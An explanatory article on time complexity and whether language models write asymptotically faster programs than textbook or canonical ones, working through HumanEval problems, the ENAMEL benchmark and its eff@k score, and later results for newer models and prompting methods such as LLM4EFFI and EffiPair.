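# Can language models find asymptotically better algorithms than the textbook ones?

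## Growth rates, textbook algorithms and three meanings of "better"

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a computer program from a description in ordinary English. Almost every programming problem has more than one correct solution, and their running times can differ by a factor of two or of many millions. The larger differences usually come from the algorithm, the method a program follows regardless of the programming language. For common tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, courses and manuals teach a standard method, the textbook algorithm. A model trained on those manuals would probably reproduce it. It is harder to say whether a model can also produce an asymptotically better algorithm, one whose advantage keeps widening as the input grows, and the answer depends a good deal on what we compare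 the model's program with.

### How running time grows

The obvious way to compare two programs is to time them, but running time changes with the hardware and the test cases. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with complexity, which reflects the structure of the algorithm. Computer scientists therefore count a program's steps and ask how the count increases with the size of the input, written n. If the input is a list, n is its length. The relation between n and the number of steps is the program's growth rate, or time complexity.

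The USACO Guide, a free training course for the USA Computing Olympiad, gives the notation's exact meaning. For two non-negative functions f and g, f(n) = O(g(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, a program that performs 3n + 100 steps is O(n), or linear, because 3n + 100 ≤ 4n for every n ≥ 100, which satisfies the condition with c = 4 and n₀ = 100. The constant c makes the factor of 3 irrelevant, and the threshold n₀ excludes small inputs, where the 100 start-up steps would dominate.

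O gives only an upper bound, so a linear-time program is also O(n²). Θ (theta) gives a tight bound. We write f(n) = Θ(g(n)) when f(n) lies between two positive constant multiples of g(n) for all large n. Programmers often write O where they mean Θ. This usually does little harm, but it can mislead someone who compares two upper bounds and assumes that the program with the larger bound is slower.

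A few growth rates cover most practical cases. A program that halves its input at every step takes O(log n) steps, or about 20 for a million items. Reading a list once is O(n), and sorting it by the usual methods is O(n log n). Going through all pairs of items is O(n²), or quadratic, and going through all triples is O(n³), or cubic.

A program can also take very different times on two inputs of the same size, and by convention its growth rate describes the worst case. *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ENAMEL benchmark for the speed of model-written programs, gives the example of searching a text of length n for a phrase of length m by trying every position. On random text, the first or second letter nearly always fails to match, so the search takes Θ(n + m) steps. If the text is all a's and the phrase is many a's followed by a b,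 every attempt runs to the end of the phrase before it fails, and the search takes Θ(nm) steps, a slowdown that tests on random text would not reveal.

*Time complexity*, a chapter of Antti Laaksonen's *Competitive Programmer's Handbook*, shows how much this matters in practice by timing three programs that find the largest sum of any contiguous stretch in a list of positive and negative numbers. The first tries every start and end and adds up the numbers between them, which takes O(n³) time. The second keeps a running total as the end moves to the right, which removes one loop and gives O(n²). The third takes linear time. It needs only one pass because the largest sum ending at position k is either the number at k alone or that number plus the largest sum ending at k − 1. For 100 numbers, there was no measurable difference between the three. For 10,000 numbers, the cubic program took more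 than ten seconds and the quadratic one a tenth of a second. For 100,000 numbers, the quadratic program took 5.3 seconds, while the linear program handled ten million numbers in a time that rounded to zero.

### What an input limit gives away

Programming contests enforce this arithmetic with time limits. Each problem states a largest possible input, and a program that exceeds the time limit earns only part of the points or none. *Distinct Numbers*, an exercise in the large online problem collection CSES, asks for the number of different values in a list of up to 200,000 integers, within one second. The naive program compares every number with every other, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ comparisons. At the USACO Guide's conservative estimate of 10⁸ operations a second for a contest server, these would take 200 seconds. Aalto University's *C++* notes for a programming course give a higher figure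 of over a billion elementary operations a second, but even 20 seconds is far too long. Sorting the list first and then counting the places where neighbours differ takes about 200,000 × 18, or 3.6 million, steps, which is well within the limit.

A contestant can also work backwards from the input limits to the required growth rate before having any idea for a solution. The USACO Guide gives a maximum n of about 7,500 for a quadratic program and 500,000 for an O(n log n) program, and treats limits near 10¹⁸ as a sign that the solution must be logarithmic or better. Laaksonen's figures for a one-second limit are 5,000 and a million respectively. The estimates differ because hidden constants and machines differ, but the differences are small because a machine ten times as fast lets a quadratic program handle an input only about three times as long. Small limits are less informative. The USACO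 Guide warns that even when n is at most 100, the intended solution could be linear.

Contest statements say how large the input can get, a strong hint that most programming requests lack. A colleague who asks for a function that counts something seldom mentions input size, and neither do the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI researchers published in 2021 to test whether models write correct code. A person or model solving such a problem has to decide unprompted whether the obvious program is efficient enough.

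### A reformulation worked through

Problem 36 of HumanEval is to count how many times the digit 7 appears in the integers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. For n = 78 the answer is 2, because 77 is the only such number that contains a 7, and it contains two. For n = 79 the answer is 3, because 78 is divisible by 13 and adds one more 7.

The direct program loops over every integer below n and, if 11 or 13 divides it, counts the sevens among its digits. Qiu and colleagues give its growth rate as Θ(n log n), because there are n integers to visit, a fixed share of them (23 in every 143) pass the test, and each of those has about log n digits to inspect. The program is short, correct and fast enough for n in the thousands.

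A faster program has to avoid visiting the integers one by one. It can do this by building them digit by digit from the left and keeping only the information about each partial number that affects what can follow. If the digits written so far form the number p, appending a digit d gives 10p + d. Whether 11 or 13 will divide the finished number depends on p only through its remainder on division by 143, which is 11 × 13, because that remainder determines the remainders for both divisors. For example, the prefixes 143 and 286 both leave remainder 0, so appending the same digits to each gives two numbers with the same remainder. The program can therefore treat all prefixes of the same length and remainder as one group.

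The program must also respect the upper limit n. If the prefix is already smaller than the corresponding digits of n, any digit may follow. If it equals them, the next digit must not exceed the next digit of n. A group's state therefore consists of the position reached, the remainder modulo 143, and whether the prefix still equals that of n. For each state the program stores the count c of prefixes in the group and the total number s of sevens they contain. Appending a digit d sends the group with remainder r to the group with remainder (10r + d) mod 143, where it adds c to the count and s to the sevens, plus a further c if d is 7. A prefix equal to that of n stays equal if d matches the next digit of n, and becomes smaller if d is smaller. After the last position, the program adds up s over all groups whose prefix is smaller than n and whose remainder is a multiple of 11 or 13. This leaves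 out n itself, which the problem excludes. Leading zeros don't affect the result, since 077 has the same remainder and the same number of sevens as 77.

The case n = 78 can be worked by hand. A first digit from 0 to 6 gives seven free prefixes with no sevens, and a first digit of 7 gives one equal prefix with one seven. Appending a digit from 0 to 7 to the equal prefix gives the free numbers 70 to 77, and appending 8 gives 78 itself. Of all the free numbers with a suitable remainder, only 77 contains a seven, and its stored total is 2.

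Grouping saves nothing for the first two digits, because every number below 143 has its own remainder, but it saves work from the third digit on. Each position has at most 143 × 2 states, with ten digits to try from each, so the work is at most 2,860 transitions per digit of n. In practice it is about half that, because only one prefix can equal that of n.

| n | Integers the loop visits | Transitions between states, at most |
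|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1,000 | 11,440 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000,000 | 20,020 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000,000,000 | 37,180 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 54,340 |

At n = 10¹² and 10⁸ steps a second, the loop takes nearly three hours for the visits alone, while the digit method takes well under a millisecond. The number of digits of n is proportional to log n, so the digit method reduces the growth rate from Θ(n log n) to Θ(log n). The first row of the table shows a difference that O and Θ leave out. The loop does less work below about n = 14,000, and the threshold n₀ in the definition excludes such cases.

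Dynamic programming stores the answers to overlapping subproblems so that each is computed only once. Contestants call the version that runs over digits "digit DP". The USACO Guide's *Digit DP* teaches it as a general recipe, with a state made of the position, a flag for having gone below the limit, and whatever else the problem requires. The expert program that Qiu and colleagues supply for problem 36 is a variant that works from the last digit upwards and tracks the remainders for 11 and 13 separately, which again makes 143 combinations. A contestant may therefore reach the step that looks like an insight in the account above by recognizing a familiar type of problem, while a programmer who had never met the recipe would have to find the grouping by remainder unaided.

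### Faster, tidier and asymptotically better

Qiu and colleagues had their human expert write each reference program in two stages, a division that is useful beyond their benchmark. In the first stage, algorithm design, the expert looked for the method with the lowest growth rate. In the second, implementation optimization, the expert wrote several versions of that method and kept the fastest. In the exercise of counting upper-case vowels at even positions in a string, every sensible method is linear, and the gain comes from using one of Python's built-in text functions, which does the work much faster than a hand-written loop. This is a constant-factor speedup, which may be large and worth having but stays roughly the same at every input size.

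Their paper also contains two attempts at problem 36 that show what can pass for an improvement. They asked two openly available models from 2024 to propose a strategy for making their own direct loops more efficient and then apply it. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, stepped through the multiples of 11 and then the multiples of 13 that are not also multiples of 11. That program looks at 24 of every 143 integers, about a sixth, so it does less work than the loop, but its work still grows linearly with the size of the input. On an input six times as large, it does about as much work as the loop did on the original. For the digit method, going from 10¹² to 10¹³ adds only one digit to process.

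Meta's Llama 3 70B condensed its loop into one line, which used the greatest common divisor of each integer and 143 to test for divisibility. The new version still visits every integer below n, and it is wrong, though it looks more mathematical and a reader judging by elegance would probably prefer it. The test accepts a common divisor of 11 or 13, so it skips multiples of 143, where the common divisor is 143. The first of these to contain a seven is 572, so from n = 573 onwards the function returns too small a number.

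### Three baselines

When people call a model's program better, they may be comparing it with any of three things. The first is the obvious program, such as the canonical solution that accompanies a benchmark problem. The second is the best program a human expert would write for the task. The third is the best known algorithm, meaning the published one with the lowest growth rate. For some problems two of these are the same, and for others all three are very different.

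| Problem | Obvious program | Expert's program | Best known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the sevens (HumanEval 36) | Θ(n log n) | Θ(log n) | Θ(log n) |
| Largest contiguous sum | O(n³) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Three numbers that sum to zero (HumanEval 40) | O(n³) | O(n²) | O(n^1.9992) |

The canonical solution is the easiest baseline to beat, because its writers wanted a correct answer and had no reason to care about speed. In HumanEval problem 40, for example, the task is to decide whether a list contains three distinct elements that sum to zero, and the canonical program tries all triples, which takes O(n³) time. A faster program goes through the pairs x and y, stores each required third value −x − y in a hash set (a structure in which looking up a value takes roughly constant time), and checks whether a later number is in the set. Algorithms courses teach this O(n²) method, so a model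 that returns it has improved asymptotically on the canonical solution without doing anything a student could not do.

The expert's program is a stricter but less definite standard, because it depends on the expert. Qiu and colleagues used the best algorithms they knew of as references but say they cannot guarantee that these are optimal, so a model's program could in principle be faster. In the first two rows of the table, no lower growth rate is possible, because any correct program has to read every digit of n, or every number in the list. For problem 40, reading the list takes only n steps, far fewer than n², so the same argument does not rule out a lower growth rate.

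Theorists know problem 40 as 3SUM, and for decades they improved on n² only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n. Many came to assume that nothing much better existed, and derived the difficulty of other problems from that assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps for integers of moderate size. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists simplified, strengthened and extended it. By the standard of the best known algorithm, a language model has asymptotically improved on a textbook method.

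The n^1.9992 algorithm is of no use to anyone who wants to solve problem 40 quickly. It improves on n² by a factor of n^0.0008, so on a list of a trillion numbers it would save only about 2 per cent of the steps, even if the hidden constants were equal. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. An expert asked for a fast program would rightly still write the quadratic algorithm.

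The best known algorithm also changes over time, so a claim that a model has beaten it needs a date as well as a growth rate. In November 2026 Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, gave a different algorithm that also beats n² by a fixed power. The best possible exponent for 3SUM is still unknown, as Carmel, Kosoburd and Krauthgamer (2026) note in *Recovery Beats Storage*. The best known exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices has been falling for longer. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) traces it from Strassen's 2.81 in 1969 to 2.371177 earlier in 2026, and then to 9/4, which OpenAI proved in October. Here too the growth rate fell without any immediate gain in speed. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released that month, the original proof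 established the exponent without constructing an algorithm and gave "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* has since supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent.

The three baselines also differ in what a model has to do to beat them. It can beat a canonical solution from memory, because textbooks include the faster method. Matching an expert may require a rarer technique, such as dynamic programming over digits, and the finished program doesn't show whether the model memorised the technique or worked it out. A model can't have memorised an algorithm that beats everything published, but such an algorithm may well combine known techniques. For example, the one for 3SUM adapts a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982.

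## Expert-written reference solutions: the ENAMEL benchmark

Beating a reference solution means little if that solution is slow. Earlier benchmarks of program speed compared models' programs with either the sample answers supplied with the problems or solutions collected from the web. Qiu and colleagues examined such answers and found many of them inefficient. For ENAMEL, they had a human expert write a new reference solution for every problem, as fast as the expert could make it, and scored models against that. They posted the benchmark in June 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

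ENAMEL's problems come from HumanEval. Qiu and colleagues kept 142 of its 164 problems and dropped those that a program can solve in a constant number of steps. Such programs finish so quickly that hardware fluctuations hide real differences in speed, and every model does well on these problems. Most of the remaining problems also look easy, but many become hard when the input is large.

ENAMEL avoids problems from contest websites, although they would have been harder, because models train on the solutions that contestants publish there. An expert wrote the reference solutions because crowdsourcing makes quality hard to guarantee and model-written solutions were too slow to serve as a standard. The expert's skill therefore limits how demanding the benchmark is.

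### Four hard problems

Qiu and colleagues print the canonical and expert solutions to five hard problems, including the digit-counting problem worked through above. In all five, the canonical solution goes through every candidate that the wording of the problem suggests, and the expert solution avoids most or all of that work.

**Problem 109** asks whether some rotation of a list of numbers is in non-decreasing order. (A rotation moves the last number to the front, any number of times.) The canonical solution compares every rotation with a sorted copy of the list, which takes O(n²) time. The expert's solution treats the list as a circle, with the first number following the last, so rotating the list only changes where the circle starts. A sorted list read around the circle drops at most once, from its largest number to its smallest. The answer is therefore yes exactly when at most one number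 in the circle is greater than the one after it. For example, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 can be rotated into order because its only drop is from 5 to 1, but 3, 5, 4, 1, 2 can't because it drops from 5 to 4 and again from 4 to 1. Counting the drops takes one pass, or O(n) time.

Problem 40 is the three-number sum from the previous section, where the canonical solution is cubic and the expert's hash set makes it quadratic. The canonical program in HumanEval+, a later edition of HumanEval with more tests and corrected answers, visits every triple in all six possible orders. Visiting each triple only once would make the program about six times faster, but it would still be cubic. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the canonical program checks up to a billion ordered triples, compared with 499,500 pairs for the expert's program. The expert's program uses more memory, because the set can grow as long as the list.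 ENAMEL scores only running time. Qiu and colleagues listed memory as future work, and BEST, a 2026 benchmark of 440 tasks, scores both.

Problem 10 is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string S. For "cata", the answer is "catac". A program can build it by finding the longest ending of S that is already a palindrome, here "ata", and appending the remaining letters in reverse. The canonical solution looks for that ending by testing the whole string, then the string without its first letter, and so on. If S has n letters, it may test n endings and read up to n letters for each, so it takes O(n²) time.

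The expert compared S with its reversal. A palindromic ending of S reads the same backwards, so the reversal must begin with it, as "atac" begins with "ata". Conversely, any string that both ends S and begins its reversal must be a palindrome. The expert's program therefore writes the reversal, a separator character and S in a row, and looks for the longest string that both begins and ends the result. Such a string is called a border. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a textbook method for finding a phrase in a text, computes borders in its preparatory step. It reads the letters once and keeps track of the longest border so far. If the next letter doesn't extend that border, the program falls back to the next shorter one instead of starting again. The border grows by at most one letter at a time, so there can't be more fallbacks than letters, and the whole computation takes Θ(n) steps.

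**Problem 154** asks whether any rotation of a string b occurs inside a string a. If b is "abc", its rotations are "abc", "bca" and "cab", so the answer for the string "xcaby" is yes. Let b have m letters and a have n. The canonical solution builds all m rotations and searches for each one. A brute-force search can take mn comparisons, so the total is O(m²n). The expert wrote b twice in a row. The string "abcabc" contains every rotation of "abc", and any three consecutive letters in it form a rotation. The answer is therefore yes exactly when a and the doubled b share a stretch of at least m letters. The expert found the longest shared stretch with a suffix automaton, a compact network of states that represents every substring of a. Building the automaton takes O(n) time and running the doubled b through it letter by letter takes O(m), for a total of O(m + n).

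| Problem | Canonical solution | Expert's solution | Worst-case steps at length 10,000, constants ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109, sorted by rotation | O(n²) | O(n) | 10⁸ against 10⁴ |
| 40, three numbers summing to zero | O(n³) | O(n²) | 10¹² against 10⁸ |
| 10, shortest palindrome | O(n²) | Θ(n) | 10⁸ against 10⁴ |
| 154, rotation inside a string | O(m²n) | O(m + n) | 10¹² against 2 × 10⁴ |

The only hard part of problem 109 is the reformulation, and the finished program is a loop that a beginner could write. Doubling the string in problem 154 is a smaller step, but the solution still needs a linear-time string algorithm, and the expert's suffix automaton takes more than forty lines of Python. The algorithms were all known already. The expert's contribution was to recognize that a simple-looking exercise could be solved with a textbook method for a different kind of problem.

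### Input levels and the Fibonacci problem

Qiu and colleagues run each program on several levels of input, with the same time limit at every level. With a single set of very large tests, every program slower than the best would time out, and the scores could not separate the slower programs from one another. Level 0 has eight small tests that filter out wrong programs. Levels 1, 2 and 3 have four tests each, at increasing sizes, and the expert made sure that they include worst-case inputs for the slower algorithms. A program that passes level 0 but times out later still counts as correct. It gets no credit for the level where it timed out, and the evaluation skips the larger levels.

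The ENAMEL paper illustrates this with HumanEval problem 55, which asks for the n-th Fibonacci number. The sequence starts with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. This definition translates directly into a recursive function that calls itself for n − 1 and n − 2. The function computes the same values over and over, making 177 calls for n = 10 and 2,692,537 for n = 30. A loop that keeps only the last two numbers needs about n additions.

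The expert's program needs far fewer steps than the loop. It uses a pair of identities that lead from position k straight to position 2k, which Nayuki's *Fast Fibonacci algorithms* gives as

F(2k) = F(k) × (2F(k+1) − F(k))

F(2k+1) = F(k+1)² + F(k)²

For example, F(5) = 5 and F(6) = 8, so the first identity gives F(10) = 5 × (16 − 5) = 55. A program can reach any n by going through its binary digits from left to right, doubling the index at each digit and adding 1 when the digit is 1. For n = 10,000, which has 14 binary digits, this takes 14 rounds.

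| Level | Largest n | Slowest method meant to pass | Growth rate in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Direct recursion | 2^Θ(n) |
| 1 | 30 | Loop over the sequence | Θ(n) |
| 2 | 9,000 | Matrix exponentiation | Θ(log n) |
| 3 | 10,000 | Doubling | Θ(log n) |

The last column holds only if every addition or multiplication counts as one step, and Fibonacci numbers soon become too long for that to be realistic. James L. Holloway estimated in a 1988 master's thesis, summarised in *How to Compute Fibonacci Numbers?*, that F(n) has about 0.694n binary digits. F(10,000) has about 6,900, far more than the 64 a processor usually handles at once. An addition takes time proportional to the length of the numbers, so the loop takes Θ(n) additions but Θ(n²) operations on single bits.

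The same correction applies to doubling. Nayuki notes that Θ(log n) is the number of operations on long integers, however long each one takes. The final round multiplies numbers of about 0.35n bits. Schoolbook long multiplication again takes a number of bit operations proportional to n², so by this count the expert's algorithm isn't asymptotically better than the loop. It is better with Karatsuba multiplication, which lowers the exponent to about 1.58. No program that outputs all 0.694n bits of the answer can finish in a number of bit operations proportional to log n. The doubling program is still much faster in practice, partly because a processor multiplies whole blocks of bits in one instruction. ENAMEL records running times, which include the time taken by all these operations.

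Levels 2 and 3 are also closer together than the other levels. Matrix exponentiation and doubling have the same growth rate, and Nayuki describes doubling as the matrix method without its redundant calculations, faster by a constant factor. Going from level 2 to level 3 therefore takes only a constant-factor speedup. Constant factors matter throughout the benchmark, because the time limit for each problem is only twice the reference solution's time on its slowest test.

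### From running times to eff@k

The score for one level compares the time a program leaves unused with the time the reference solution leaves unused. Let T be the time limit, t the program's time on its slowest test at that level, and t* the reference solution's time on its slowest test there. The level score is

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*)

A program as fast as the reference solution scores 1, a faster one scores slightly more than 1, and one that reaches the time limit scores 0. The score of a correct program is the weighted average over the three levels,

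e = (3f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃) / 10

in which the weights 3, 3 and 4 give the largest inputs the most influence. A wrong program scores 0, however fast it is.

Suppose that the time limit is 2 seconds and the reference solution takes 0.2 seconds at level 1. A candidate takes 0.5 seconds there and times out at levels 2 and 3. Its level 1 score is (2 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.2), or about 0.83, and its other two level scores are 0. The overall score is 3 × 0.83 / 10 = 0.25. Taking 2.5 times as long as the expert's solution at level 1 lowered the overall score by only 0.05, while the timeouts lowered it by 0.7.

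A program that uses the expert's own algorithm but runs half as fast can score lower than one with a worse algorithm. If the reference solution takes 0.2, 0.5 and 1 seconds at the three levels, the slower program takes 0.4, 1 and 2 seconds. It scores 0.89 and 0.67 on the first two levels and 0 on the third, where it hits the time limit, for a total of 0.47. A program whose running time grows faster with input size, but which matches the expert on small and medium inputs and times out on large ones, would score 0.6. A low ENAMEL score can therefore mean either a poor algorithm or a slow implementation of an excellent one.

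The formula has one clear advantage over the more familiar speedup, which is the reference solution's time divided by the program's time. When an evaluation stops a program at the time limit, its full running time is unknown, but speedup is calculated as if the program had finished at that moment, so even an infinite loop gets some credit. Qiu and colleagues ranked models by both measures. Under speedup, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, the two open models from the attempts described earlier, overtook GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest line of models at the time.

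Models give different answers to the same request, so the benchmark also needs a score for several attempts. The usual measure of correctness, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. Giving each correct program a 1 and each wrong one a 0 turns this into the expected maximum of k numbers, and eff@k keeps that form but replaces the ones and zeros with efficiency scores:

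eff@k = the expected value of max(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ)

averaged over all problems. To estimate it, the authors generate n programs, with n larger than k, and average the maximum over every possible choice of k among them. With three programs that score 0, 0.25 and 1, and k = 2, the three possible pairs have maxima of 0.25, 1 and 1, so the estimate is 0.75. No sampling of pairs is necessary, because sorting the scores gives the average directly. The authors prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance is at most k/n times that of a single draw of k programs. For Llama 3 70B and k = 10, the standard deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.08.

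Eff@k depends on some arbitrary settings, such as the time limit. GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 of 0.470 would have been 0.421 with a limit of 1.5 times the reference solution's time on its slowest test, and 0.541 with a limit of 3.5 times. Using the scores to compare programs under the same settings is safer than reading 0.470 as "47 per cent as good as an expert".

### The results of 2024

Qiu and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2024 or before, and none came close to the expert. GPT-4 wrote a correct program for 83 per cent of the problems, but its eff@1 was 0.454. The canonical solutions also fell far short of the expert, though they scored slightly higher than GPT-4, with 0.455 for HumanEval's and 0.513 for HumanEval+'s. On the new tests, 27 of the HumanEval+ solutions exceeded the time limit and four were wrong.

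Wrong programs score 0, so eff@1 depends on both correctness and speed. With one program per problem, dividing eff@1 by pass@1 gives the average efficiency score of the correct programs.

| Source of the programs | eff@1 | pass@1 | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.470 | 0.796 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.454 | 0.831 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.421 | 0.746 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.401 | 0.789 | 0.51 |
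| ChatGPT | 0.364 | 0.683 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval canonical solutions | 0.455 | 0.908 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval+ canonical solutions | 0.513 | 0.972 | 0.53 |

By this measure, the correct programs from GPT-4 and the other models were about as efficient as the canonical ones. That fits the suspicion that a model asked for a function writes what most programmers would write. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the problems they solved were probably the easier ones, on which a simple program is more often good enough.

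In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether the expert's solutions are really faster than the canonical ones, but they seem to have timed the programs on HumanEval's small correctness tests, not on ENAMEL's levels. They ran both sets of solutions 30 times each and found the expert's significantly faster on only 11 of 164 tasks. In problem 40, they report, the longest list in the tests had six numbers, and at that size a cubic program is as good as any. ENAMEL has only 142 problems, however, and 27 canonical solutions ran out of time on it, which could hardly have happened with inputs that small.

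They then had language models write tests with larger inputs for 138 of the tasks that had shown no difference. The expert's solution was significantly faster on 86 of these tasks with one model's tests and on 82 with another's. Presumably most of the reference solutions are meaningfully faster, but only on inputs larger than those in HumanEval's own tests.

The scores so far cover all kinds of inefficiency. To isolate the choice of algorithm, Qiu and colleagues picked out 20 problems on which the best algorithm has a much lower growth rate than the obvious ones, including the examples above. ChatGPT, the weakest of OpenAI's three models in the study, had an eff@1 of 0.120 on them and a pass@1 of 0.488. With 100 attempts at each problem, it found a correct program for nearly every one (a pass@100 of 0.950), but its eff@100 was only 0.483. That was the highest eff@100 on these problems among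 the models sampled repeatedly. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are missing from this comparison because Qiu and colleagues took only one program per problem from them to limit costs.

A second subset has 75 problems where the gain comes from implementation. In the vowel-counting exercise described earlier, half of the models' programs were correct, but the average efficiency score was 0.03. Phind Code Llama V2, a programming model built on Meta's Llama, had an eff@1 of 0.351 and an eff@100 of 0.732 on this subset. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rise to chance, since a model that writes the same method in a hundred slightly different ways will occasionally produce a fast version. On the algorithm-design problems, the same model's score rose only from 0.185 to 0.401.

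Chance doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's results, though. Its score on the 20 design problems quadrupled when it got a hundred attempts instead of one, while its pass rate only doubled, so some of the later programs must have been better than a typical first one. Getting that gain requires running all hundred programs on large inputs and keeping the fastest.

### Asking for a faster algorithm

HumanEval's exercises don't mention speed, so a model could reasonably assume the user wants a short, readable program. Qiu and colleagues tested whether this explains the models' inefficient code by asking Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, the strongest open models in their study, for "the most efficient algorithm". The request made almost no difference. Llama's eff@1 went from 0.421 to 0.418 with the same pass rate, and Mixtral's went from 0.408 to 0.426 while its pass rate fell slightly.

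They then concentrated on problem 36, the count of sevens. Both models began with the direct loop. When asked to criticise and improve their own programs, the models produced the two rewrites discussed in the previous section, which still took linear time. The prompt in the last experiment named the technique that contest courses teach: "Complete the following function with a dynamic programming over digits".

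Llama described its program as dynamic programming over digits but wrote the same loop as before, and its own explanation correctly gave the time as O(n). Mixtral did build a table, but with one entry for every integer below n instead of one per state of a digit position, as the method requires. Its program was also wrong, because it added 1 whenever a suitable number ended in 7 and ignored sevens anywhere else. For n = 78 it returns 1, counting only one of the two sevens in 77, but Mixtral listed the expected result, 2, as the program's output.

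Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability and that better prompts would not supply it. That seems right for these two models on this problem, since a hint that broad would be enough for most trained contestants. But one problem and two models are little evidence for a general claim about language models, and the claim is now out of date.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

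The first reruns changed how the model was prompted. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4EFFI*, argued against refining a finished program, because the refined program inherits the algorithm of the first draft. In their procedure, the model restates the task precisely, proposes five algorithms with their growth rates and pseudocode, and collects implementation advice before writing any programs. It also writes 20 test cases, checks them, and keeps the program that passes the most.

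Compared with a baseline prompt that already asked for correct and efficient code, the procedure raised eff@1 from 0.511 to 0.604 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and from 0.476 to 0.553 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gains for GPT-4o mini and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba were below 0.02.

In *EffiPair*, Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) ran newer models and repeated the procedure of Ye and colleagues with the same models, settings and hardware throughout. Their results allow a comparison across two years of development.

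| Model | Asked directly: eff@1 / pass@1 | Average score of correct programs | Algorithms first: eff@1 / pass@1 | Average score of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.498 / 0.838 | 0.59 | 0.425 / 0.711 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.562 / 0.944 | 0.60 | 0.637 / 0.880 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (2026) | 0.564 / 0.937 | 0.60 | 0.759 / 0.887 | 0.85 |

When asked directly, the newer models wrote more correct programs than GPT-4o mini, but their correct programs were no more efficient, so the whole rise in eff@1 came from correctness. Planning made the newer models' correct programs more efficient, but not GPT-4o mini's. The average efficiency score of DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's correct programs rose from 0.60 to 0.85, without the model seeing any of ENAMEL's tests. Planning used about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, compared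 with 300 for the direct request, and made the model's programs correct somewhat less often.

It seems that the newer model can find faster programs but often doesn't look for them when asked directly. That would overturn the 2024 conclusion that prompting makes no difference. There are two reasons for caution. First, the procedure includes advice on implementation as well as a search for algorithms, and Hajizadeh and Jana give one figure for all 142 problems, with no separate result for the 20 that depend on the growth rate. Second, Qiu and colleagues published their reference solutions with the benchmark, so models trained since then may have seen them.

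Self-criticism, which had failed on problem 36, did no better in the newer tests. A model that tries to speed up a program without running it is quite likely to break it. Hajizadeh and Jana also ran ECCO, an earlier method in which a model comments on its own program in words and then rewrites it. GPT-5 mini scored 0.615 with ECCO's plain request for a program and 0.457 after self-criticism, and its pass rate fell from 0.923 to 0.732. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash also did worse after self-criticism.

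Hajizadeh and Jana's own method, EffiPair, does run the programs. It samples three, picks the fastest correct one and a slower one of similar structure, and shows the model both, along with measurements of where each spends its time. The model then writes an improved version, and the cycle repeats once. They applied it to four models from 2026, none of them its maker's largest.

| Model | One program, most likely wording | One program, random sampling | EffiPair |
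|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.609 | 0.790 | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.753 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.739 |

The first column is the closest match to GPT-4's 2024 result, which also came from always choosing the likeliest next word. In that column, the four models scored 0.10 to 0.16 higher than GPT-4. Most of the difference is again correctness, since their correct programs averaged between 0.59 and 0.63. Random sampling alone then added 0.07 to 0.18, about as much as two years of progress in the models, which is a good reason not to compare eff@1 figures from different papers too closely.

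Gemini's score of 0.909 is close to the expert's level, but Gemini reached it with help from EffiPair, which uses 16 of ENAMEL's 20 test cases per problem to reject incorrect programs along the way. The final timing is a separate run.

A worked example in the paper suggests where the improvement comes from. The problem, from another benchmark of program speed called Mercury, is to count the attendance records of n days with fewer than two absences and no three late days in a row. One of DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's three first programs listed all 3ⁿ records and timed out. The other two already ran in linear time, using dynamic programming with six states, one for each combination of absences so far (0 or 1) and current run of late days (0, 1 or 2). Two rounds of EffiPair cut the running time of the better one from 900 to 100 milliseconds by replacing its small tables with six plain variables. The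 asymptotic improvement from 3ⁿ to n was therefore present before refinement, which added a ninefold constant-factor speedup, a large gain on a benchmark like ENAMEL.

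## Measuring a program's growth rate

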